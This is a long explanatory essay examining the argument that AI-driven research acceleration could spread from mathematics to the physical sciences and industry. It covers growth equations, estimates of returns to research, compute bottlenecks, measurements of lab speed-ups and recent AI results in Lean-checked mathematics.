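# Could AI speed up mathematics, then the physical sciences, then engineering? The argument for an intelligence explosion that reaches the physical world, and its weak points

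## What is the scenario, and where does it come from?

An intelligence explosion is a large, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, in which advances that would have taken years take months or less. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in the 1960s, thinking mainly of machines that design better machines. Later forecasters extended it to the physical world. They expect AI to speed up mathematics, then the natural sciences, then the building of robots, factories and power plants, which would help produce still better AI. They call the last part an industrial explosion, meaning rapid, compounding growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour.

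The argument has four steps:

1. AI speeds up mathematics and other purely digital work, including programming and AI research itself.
2. This speeds up the physical sciences, meaning here physics, chemistry and biology.
3. Faster science, together with AI labour, speeds up engineering and production.
4. More chips, energy and machines then produce better AI, and the round starts again.

Most accounts contain all four steps in some form, but they differ on where the process starts and which step drives the rest.

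Compute means computing hardware and the amount of calculation it can do. AI companies use it to train models and to run copies of the finished ones, so a company that doubles its compute can run roughly twice as many copies at once. This is why forecasters talk about AI as a workforce that can grow much faster than a human one.

A feedback loop is a process whose output raises its own future rate of output, as when savings earn interest. Diminishing returns to research work against this, because each advance in a field tends to take more effort than the last. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* describes economic history as a contest between the two, in which innovators use up the easy ideas while a growing economy lets people explore more ideas. Computer chips show both effects. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*,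 an explainer from a careers-advice organisation, research effort on chips has risen 18-fold since 1971. The number of transistors on a chip grew about a million-fold between 1971 and 2011. Progress took more and more effort, but the number of transistors grew far more than the effort did.

Finally, a bottleneck, or weak link, is a necessary task or input that stays slow or scarce and so limits the whole process. For example, if a drug takes a month to design and six years to test on patients, a machine that designs it in an hour shortens the whole process by only about a month.

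### From Good's machine to automated researchers

Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine might help to write its own programs. Good turned the idea into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many writers date to 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could do the same again, and human intelligence "would be left far behind".

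Good's argument gives a reason to expect a better machine, but no reason to expect the improvements to stay large or come quickly. A series of ever smaller gains, each taking longer than the last, would fit his premises just as well. His timing did not hold up either. In a passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

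The physical part of the scenario is nearly as old. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby. They would educate the second machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good then expected "an explosive development in science", meaning progress far faster than any science had ever seen. Medicine would make giant strides every month, and robots designed by the machines would put people out of work. Good's guess for the date was 1978. His account roughly outlines steps 1 to 3. The editor of the volume replied that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. The editor's example, psychical research, now looks weak, but sceptics still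 make the same objection about biology.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 165-page essay series, *Situational Awareness*, filled in much of what Good had left out. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he then founded an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The fund launched alongside the essays, so he has a financial stake in their forecast.

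In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), Aschenbrenner argues that AI only has to automate AI research to set off an intelligence explosion. AI could do this work without a physical body, because it consists of reading papers, having ideas, testing them on a computer and interpreting the results. He expected the hardware of about 2027 to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading lab when he wrote. He claimed that a million times more researchers would make progress only ten times faster, which would still fit a decade of improvements in algorithms into a year or less. By his estimate, those improvements would multiply what a given amount of hardware can achieve by 100,000 or more.

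The figure is only ten mostly because experiments need compute, and the automated researchers would have no more of it than the people they replaced. Aschenbrenner considers this the most important bottleneck, but he argues that they would waste far less compute, since they could check every line of code before a run and skip experiments whose results they could predict. He asked colleagues at AI labs, who agreed that avoiding silly bugs and low-value runs should cut compute use by a factor of three to ten on most projects. A lot of the timetable depends on this informal poll.

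The acceleration then spreads. Aschenbrenner regards robotics as mainly a problem of algorithms, with the hardware well on its way to being good enough, so in his scenario the automated researchers solve it. People manage the factories at first, then AI directs human workers, and finally robots run the factories alone. Billions of AI scientists and engineers make roughly the twentieth century's technological progress in less than a decade, and the economy grows by 30% a year or more. He allows a few years of delay for robots, and more for regulation and public resistance. Mathematics has no special role in this scenario. AI research serves as step 1, and everything afterwards follows from having better AI.

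### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the Oxford research institute Forethought, use numerical estimates to argue for a broader claim, that AI will probably drive a hundred years' worth of technological progress in under ten years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start with the size of the research workforce. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. For AI, companies add about 2.5 times more hardware for running models each year, and the computation needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year. Multiplying these two trends, they estimate that the "AI population" grows about 25-fold a year, or 2,400%, which is some 600 times the human growth rate. While AI contributes little to research, this growth has little effect on the total. But once AI's contribution matches that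 of the world's roughly ten million human researchers, which they think likely within two decades, total research effort starts to grow at roughly the AI rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that making a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow 600-fold or more over the ten years. The increase is much more than tenfold because they allow for two kinds of diminishing returns. "Fishing out" means that the more a field has already discovered, the more work the next discovery takes. "Stepping on toes" means that adding researchers in parallel brings less and less, for instance because they duplicate one another's work. The table compares the research effort they think the century requires with what they expect AI to supply.

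| Research effort over ten years | Total increase | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for a century of progress | 600-fold or more | about 1.9-fold |
| Needed, with an allowance for experiments and equipment | 10,000-fold | about 2.5-fold |
| Supplied by AI, conservative case | 10 million-fold | 5-fold |
| Supplied by AI, aggressive case | 100 trillion-fold | 25-fold |

In the conservative case, training runs stop getting bigger when AI matches human researchers, and AI never sets off a self-sustaining loop of software improvement. The supply still exceeds the need a thousand times over. (Elsewhere the paper gives the low end as ten billion-fold, which does not match its own table, but either number is more than enough.) This margin is the argument's main strength, because the conclusion would hold even if the trends slowed a great deal.

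The allowance for experiments is much shakier. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research needs laboratories, equipment and waiting time, and that more thinking helps less and less without them. They assume that these limits multiply the required research effort by ten. This implies that enough extra thought can always make up for a missing experiment. But if a question can't be answered until somebody runs a two-year trial, no amount of thinking can replace the trial, however large the AI workforce is.

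They reply that AI researchers could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most informative experiments. They also point out that overall progress is an average, so the world might still get its century of progress from mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology even if medicine did not advance.

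The point about averages seems right, but it supports the headline claim more than the four-step argument. A century of progress made up mostly of theorems and software would meet the definition, yet it might include no better robots. Steps 3 and 4 depend on progress in specific areas, such as motors, batteries, chip factories and power plants. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress in these areas. They argue that once AI can replace human guidance and robots can replace human hands, human labour will no longer limit production, and the extra power and chips will allow further growth in AI.

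People who accept this general picture disagree about its pace, and 80,000 Hours divides them into two camps. One, with backgrounds mostly in mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science, expects AI to improve its own algorithms so fast that the intelligence explosion takes 3 to 12 months, with industry following. The other, mostly economists, is skeptical of this feedback loop and expects growth in chips and robots (step 4, the end of the sequence) to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

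### "Solve Everything"

The version with the most explicit order and dates comes from Peter Diamandis, a co-founder of the XPrize competitions. In an early version, reported in 21st Century Tech's *What Peter Diamandis Meant When He Said AI Will Solve Everything*, Diamandis predicted that AI would solve mathematics within about a year, followed by physics, chemistry and biology, and then engineering. In February 2026 Diamandis and Alexander Wissner-Gross expanded this into "Solve Everything: Achieving Abundance by 2035", a 92-page text that drew praise and derision, according to Daily Friend's *The giddy side of AI* (2026).

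Wissner-Gross laid out the schedule in the newsletter The Innermost Loop. In this schedule, AI masters "pure information" (mathematics, code and physics) in 2026 and 2027, then chemistry, materials science and biology from 2028 to 2031. The biology depends on a "Virtual Cell", a simulation good enough to make the human body a software problem. From 2032 to 2035, AI turns energy, climate, food and infrastructure into services as dependable as a dial tone. An "Abundance Flywheel" connects the phases, with the profits from using compute to solve one hard problem funding work on the next.

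The text is advocacy with dates attached rather than a model. Wissner-Gross calls it a blueprint and an attempt to turn the exponential curve "into a construction schedule". It gives instructions to executives, policymakers and philanthropists. Abundance by 2035 is only one of its three scenarios. In another, online advertising and grant-seeking absorb the benefits of AI, and in the third, a safety incident halts progress. It makes sense to read the dates mainly as targets that Diamandis and Wissner-Gross want people to aim for, and to give them much less weight as forecasts.

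Physics has moved up since the early version and now sits beside mathematics. That placement suits the parts of physics that people can finish at a desk, but MacAskill and Moorhouse single out high-energy particle physics as a field where slow and expensive experiments would hold AI back. Energy comes in the last phase. If that is right, the first six years of the plan have to run on power plants that people plan and build in more or less the ordinary way, and step 4 contributes little until the 2030s.

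### Does each step cause the next?

The sequence could be causal, with better mathematics leading to better physics and chemistry, and those leading to better machines. Alternatively, the same advances in AI may drive progress in all these fields, and the steps come in this order only because some work is harder to automate.

The sources mostly support the second reading for steps 1 and 2. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster progress where pure reasoning or simulation is enough, and slower progress where experiments are slow or costly. 80,000 Hours expects mathematics to move quickly because it can be done virtually, until AI's inability to act in the physical world becomes the limit. In both accounts the common cause is more capable AI, and neither relies on new theorems to speed up chemistry. "Solve Everything" mixes the two readings. Its phases run from pure information to planetary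 systems, which is an order of difficulty, but its flywheel is a causal claim, as is its idea of "spillover", in which solving the hardest problem in a field creates the tools for the rest.

The choice affects how much anyone should conclude from success in mathematics. If step 1 causes step 2, great results in mathematics are a reason to expect faster chemistry soon. If mathematics is merely easier to automate, the same results show how capable AI has become, but not how much a lack of thinking was holding chemistry back. For steps 3 and 4, only the causal reading works, because Aschenbrenner's robot factories need algorithms that somebody has to find first, and new chips cannot run AI until a factory has made them.

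## When does a process that improves itself speed up, and when does it fade?

Good's argument left open whether each new machine would improve on the last by as much as before, or by less and less. Economists have an equation for a very similar problem, and most recent work on intelligence explosions starts from it. It applies most directly to a software-only feedback loop, in which a company keeps the same chips while its AI systems find better algorithms, and the better algorithms let those chips do more AI research. (Loops that also run through new chips are slower, because somebody has to build the factories.)

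### An equation for research

Let A stand for software efficiency, meaning the amount of AI work that a company gets out of a given amount of compute. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally able model. Let L stand for the number of researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes the following equation from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe how ideas accumulate across a whole economy:

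dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which efficiency rises. On the right, δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much, and if it is 0.5, they produce only about 40% more. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

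growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth the same researchers can achieve. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero.

Full automation means that the workforce no longer has a fixed size. Once AI does all the research, the number of researchers is the number of copies the company can run, which is its compute C multiplied by its efficiency A. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

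growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, A is the only quantity on the right side of the equation that changes. If λ is larger than β, growth gets faster as efficiency rises. If they are equal, growth stays constant, and if λ is smaller, growth fades.

Forecasters usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and call it the returns to research effort. The threshold is 1. In Jones's equation, each doubling of research effort eventually produces r doublings of efficiency. After automation, a doubling of efficiency is also a doubling of the workforce. So when r is 1.5, one doubling of the workforce leads to one and a half more, and the process sustains itself. When r is 0.8, each doubling leads to less than one more, and the process fades.

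Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent of A in dA/dt once AI does the research, which is 1+λ−β. Its threshold is also 1, but with λ = 1 and β = 0.6, for example, Ord's exponent is 1.4 and the ratio is 1.67. From here on, r means the ratio.

### Two worked cases

Suppose g is the growth rate of efficiency at the moment of full automation. Solving the equation gives the time until progress is ten times as fast:

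time = 0.9 ÷ ((λ−β) × g)

If λ = 1 and β = 0.6, and efficiency starts out tripling every year (close to the recent rate for training language models), the initial continuous growth rate is 1.10 per year. Progress becomes ten times as fast after 0.9 ÷ (0.4 × 1.10), or about two years. By then efficiency has risen 316-fold, and what used to be a year's progress takes five weeks.

With β raised to 1.2 and everything else unchanged, the exponent λ−β becomes −0.2. The growth rate then falls from the first day and halves after about four and a half years.

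| | β = 0.6 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.67 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Efficiency after one year | 4.3 times the start | 3 times | 2.7 times |
| Efficiency after two years | 196 times | 9 times | 6.2 times |
| Pace after two years | 8.3 times the start | unchanged | 0.7 times |
| Time until efficiency is 316 times the start | 2 years | 5.2 years | 9.8 years |

A process that fades still improves, and even in the last column software becomes 316 times as efficient within a decade. The three columns differ little after one year, so somebody measuring efficiency with the usual noisy benchmarks could easily mistake one for another until well into the second year, when the first column is already rising steeply.

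These calculations assume that the pace does not jump when AI takes over the research, but it might. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that a model needs about half a million tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. If expert-level AI needed no more computing power to run than today's models, those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. In the equation, adding that many researchers would raise the pace immediately, whatever the value of r, which would determine only whether the pace then rose or fell.

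Trusting the equation that far would be unwise, because economists tested it on economies growing by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, point out that the equation sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. Real researchers, human or AI, have to wait for experiments to finish and often need one result before they can start on the next.

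### How long one turn of the loop takes

In the first worked case, the pace keeps rising past tenfold and reaches infinity after about 2.3 years. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and on a graph the curve approaches a vertical line. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, since some limit would stop the rise first. He also thinks the equation makes a singularity look easier to reach than it is, because it treats improvement as continuous.

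AI improves in steps. A company must design, train, test and deploy a model before the model can help develop its successor. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time, and shows that whether and how a singularity occurs depends on it.

He illustrates this with a toy model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years, and each new generation works twice as fast as the last. The second then takes one year, the third six months, the fourth three months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so the model reaches a singularity, with infinitely many generations in a finite time.

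The improvements could instead grow while the generation time stays at six months. The first generation might double efficiency, the next quadruple it, and the next multiply it by eight. At that rate, efficiency would rise 1,024-fold after two years and about two million-fold after three. This is faster than exponential growth, but efficiency never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of generations can pass by any given date. Ord proves that without a shrinking generation time there is no singularity, however large the improvements are. The generation time also has to shrink fast enough. If generations last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length still grows without limit.

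A generation time of nearly zero seems very unlikely. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. If the generation times in Solomonoff's sequence stopped shrinking at three months and each generation doubled efficiency, efficiency would settle into growing 16-fold a year. Measured in doublings per year, that is only two and a half times the pace of software that triples in efficiency every year. To reach ten times that pace with three-month generations, each model would have to be almost 16 times as efficient as the one before.

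Some loops are much shorter. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, and companies can improve a finished model with further training instead of starting again. Ord thinks the very short loops would soon run out of gains, because they change only a small part of the system. He expects growth to go through roughly three phases, accelerating while the generation time falls, continuing as a fast exponential once that time can fall no further, and finally levelling off.

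This result counts against the most extreme forecasts. It matters less for an intelligence explosion that means years of progress in months, since that needs no singularity, and Ord warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up would be dangerous. The result also makes early signs harder to interpret. Ord points out that some measure of AI ability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after without ever reaching a singularity. Many modellers would take those figures as the start of one.

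### Estimates of r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from historical data that the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, examined how strongly those data support that conclusion. They measured research effort in three fields by the number of published papers and compared it with the growth of software efficiency in each. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

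The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval for language models, from 1.07 to 3.21, is the only one that lies entirely above 1. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) start at 0.73 and 0.38.

Chan and colleagues average the three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With efficiency doubling every four and a half months at the start, they calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. (The formula above gives 15. Their figure is higher because they count in whole doublings.) But a λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double their output, and λ is usually included to account for researchers getting in one another's way. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the formula would give 21 months instead of 15. So whether progress accelerates depends only on r,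 but how soon it becomes ten times as fast depends on the gap between λ and β.

Counting papers is also a poor way to measure research effort. Language models use "residual connections", an idea heavily inspired by computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind them. Chan and colleagues raise a more worrying problem, which is that compute grew rapidly during the years in question, and some inventions, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only at large scale. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore come from bigger computers, in which case r would be lower with compute fixed. However, most estimates leave out gains from refining models after their main training, and including them would raise r.

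Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, using OpenAI's spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85. With compute weighted at two thirds and staff at one third, research effort grew at about 1.15, while efficiency grew at about 1.1. That puts r at roughly 0.96, almost exactly on the threshold.

### Do experiments need ever more compute?

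So far, extra AI researchers have counted as extra research. That leaves out the bottleneck that Aschenbrenner considered most important, the compute for experiments.

Ho and Whitfill suppose that compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and labour for one third, roughly in line with how AI companies spend their research money. Adding labour without compute would then be only a third as effective, and every estimate of r would fall by a factor of three. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.4 to 0.63. In the worked case that took off in two years, r would drop from 1.67 to 0.56 and progress would fade. This weakens the software-only argument more than any other single adjustment.

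Whether the adjustment is right depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. Cutting r to a third is correct if the elasticity is exactly 1. If it is above 1, clever researchers can make up for scarce compute, and r needs no cut in the long run. If it is below 1, compute limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are.

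In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute compute for researchers. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if substitution is easy, companies should have bought much more compute per researcher. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.6, which supports the argument for an intelligence explosion.

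They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments at close to the scale of the best current models rather than compute as such. Those models keep growing, so each experiment needs more and more compute. Better algorithms do not help, because they raise the effective compute for experiments and for the final model by the same proportion. On this assumption they estimated the elasticity at about zero, meaning that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

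Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.6 to 0.89 when they priced compute differently. That puts it below 1, where compute does set a ceiling, though they call the result qualitatively similar.

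A bottleneck that rules out endless acceleration could still allow several years of progress in a much shorter time, unless the elasticity is close to zero. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through an elasticity of about 0.83, and finds that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. With the λ of 1 and β of 0.6 from the first worked case, a boost of that size would raise efficiency about 290-fold in a year and a half before harder ideas slowed progress to its original pace. If efficiency tripled each year, the same gain would take just over five years. This is a best case, since it assumes unlimited labour from the first day.

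Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute mixed. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might get better at this. But the most important inventions might work only at full scale.

### Signs of acceleration inside the labs

AI now does much of the work. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This second measure is more relevant to the theory, because however much code AI writes, a person who decides what to build and checks the result can still limit the pace.

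The best evidence on whether this speeds anything up comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, at the company's invitation. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the speedup, and guessed that about 80% of the speedup came from using AI. It gave little weight to informal polls in which some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them 12 times as fast.

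Scores from newer, unreleased models make it hard to attribute the change to a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, though *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the public models alone would allow that explanation. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* compares METR's estimate with the threshold in Anthropic's own policy, which is two years of progress in one, and the two are about the same.

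Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also acknowledges that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that conclusion.

Even if the doubling is real, we can't infer r from it. In Jones's equation, extra labour speeds up research whether r is 0.5 or 1.5. The value of r matters later, when people no longer contribute much, because it determines whether the pace keeps rising without more compute. Anthropic's compute was still growing, and its researchers told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains have not yet reached the level an intelligence explosion requires, though the newest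 systems are probably getting close.

METR also tracks each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Chan and colleagues report that horizons doubled about every seven months at first, and about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continued, by mid-2028 AI could complete tasks that take people several months, as many AI research projects do. When Ord wrote, the longest tasks in METR's test took people 16 hours, so the test could not measure longer horizons.

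Most of the tasks involve software and have answers that a computer can check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they make AI look more capable than it is, because internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real, messier research work. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's trend would predict. Ord objects on more theoretical grounds that a time horizon is rather like a machine's average time between failures. It could therefore become infinite once a model stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, even if the model learned slowly and had no original ideas.

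METR has also tested AI on a small piece of actual AI research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as quickly as possible, and since 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six AI models tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. People had needed about $2,500 of work for each 1%. Stronger models have appeared since, so the result is somewhat out of date. It still shows what a high β looks like in practice, because the models started after volunteers had found nearly 80 improvements, including the easy ones.

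AI researchers mostly take the self-improvement loop seriously. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI gets very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research cycles alone. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Sixteen expressed some doubt about explosive growth, and 11 brought up compute as a limit. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate.

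Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers have seen more of the technology, but they have more to gain from believing in it. The sample leans towards people interested in the subject. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, found some of them by searching for papers on self-improvement, and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

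### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad made the best-known recent case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), before most of the evidence existed. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Chan and colleagues defend a weaker claim, that years of AI progress could happen in months, and several of Thorstad's objections are much less effective against it.

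Thorstad starts from the fact that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s it produced less than one. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so AI researchers would face it too. Chan and colleagues agree, but they reply that β already accounts for this and that the AI workforce might grow fast enough to compensate, which human workforces in drug research never did.

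This seems a fair answer if β stays constant, but nobody knows whether it would. Thorstad criticises the philosopher David Chalmers for defending sustained acceleration with a single example, the gap between Alan Turing and an average person, because one point on a curve can't show where the curve goes next. The estimates of r use much more data but have a milder form of the same weakness, since they describe the last decade or so of AI research and an intelligence explosion would have to go far beyond it. Ord also concludes, from the mathematics, that a high r over some period is evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one.

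Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine tenths of the steps in an algorithm became instant and the rest stayed the same, the algorithm would run only ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues reply that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if other tasks are automated quickly enough. Their reply is weak because it relies on a theoretical model, which includes hardware as well as software, and they admit that they have no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. But even the tenfold speedup in Thorstad's example would be large, since research at that speed would do a decade's work in a year.

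He also objects that growth eventually runs into physical limits. His main example is the computer chip, where engineers struggle with heat and with parts only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chan and colleagues accept that r must fall below 1 at some point, but say nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Limits on chips are weak evidence of how much better the software could get.

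His most interesting objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in compute has brought only linear gains in performance. These gains look linear partly because of the scale used to measure them. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially.

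The rest of the objection is harder to dismiss, because Jones's equation, as forecasters use it, describes AI that becomes cheaper to run and therefore more numerous. Ord says "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name, though he regards it as a lower bound because AI could also work on becoming smarter. Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would achieve very little. To account for smarter AI, Chan and colleagues assume that gains in training efficiency translate into proportionally more effective researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It could err in either direction, since one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

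Thorstad demands extraordinary evidence for an intelligence explosion, and in 2022 there was little evidence of any kind. The case for a large speed-up has since become much stronger, because AI does much of the work at leading labs and at least one of them seems to be moving about twice as fast as before. But the case for acceleration that sustains itself without more compute still depends on estimates of r that fall on both sides of 1, and on an elasticity that could be 2.6 or zero. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly by giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves the algorithms.

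## How much mathematics can AI now do?

AI research may run short of compute for experiments, but mathematics needs hardly any experiments. A model can attempt a proof using only computing time, and a failed attempt costs little, whereas a failed drug trial can set researchers back years. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the company's prices.

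A computer can also check the answers, provided that somebody writes the proof in a strict enough language, usually one called Lean. Lean relies on a link between logic and programming, which The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes. A statement corresponds to a type of data, and a proof corresponds to a program that produces data of that type. Take the statement that two even numbers always have an even sum. A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so the proof is a program that takes two numbers with their halves and returns half of their sum. (It adds the two halves.)

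A small part of Lean, the kernel, then checks that the program has the right type. Lean has had bugs, but the kernel has versions in several programming languages. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

### How a model learns from its own proofs

Because the check is automatic, a model can train on its own successes. AI researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. With Lean, it works roughly like this:

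1. Researchers collect many mathematical statements in Lean, from easy to very hard.
2. The model writes a large number of attempted proofs of each statement.
3. Lean accepts the valid proofs and rejects the rest.
4. Training adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to reason as it did in the accepted proofs.
5. The improved model proves some statements that it could not prove before, and these give it new successes to learn from.

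Nobody has to know a proof in advance. If one attempt in a thousand works, Lean identifies it and the model can learn from it. But the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, so the loop needs a supply of problems that the model can only just solve.

The method was already working in 2025. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, says that an AI system from the company Harmonic used the language that July to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems in less than a month of training. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this came from training on checked answers, and how much from larger models or more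 computing time per problem.

Checked proofs can also be reused directly in later proofs. The company AxiomMath used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. According to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*, people and AI agents can now build on its theorems.

This kind of training rewards a proof only for being valid, not for being readable or answering a question people care about. We would therefore expect models to improve faster at proving theorems than at explaining or choosing them, and the record of 2026 mostly fits that expectation.

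### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed.

Real results came soon afterwards. In February 2026, mathematicians set ten research-level questions that models were unlikely to have seen in training, and AI solved more than half of them within a week, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous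 problem. The ten results in August settled three more Erdős problems.

People still chose the problems. In July an Anthropic model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 and concerns when the input of certain formulas can be worked out from the output. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem to Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and announced the result.

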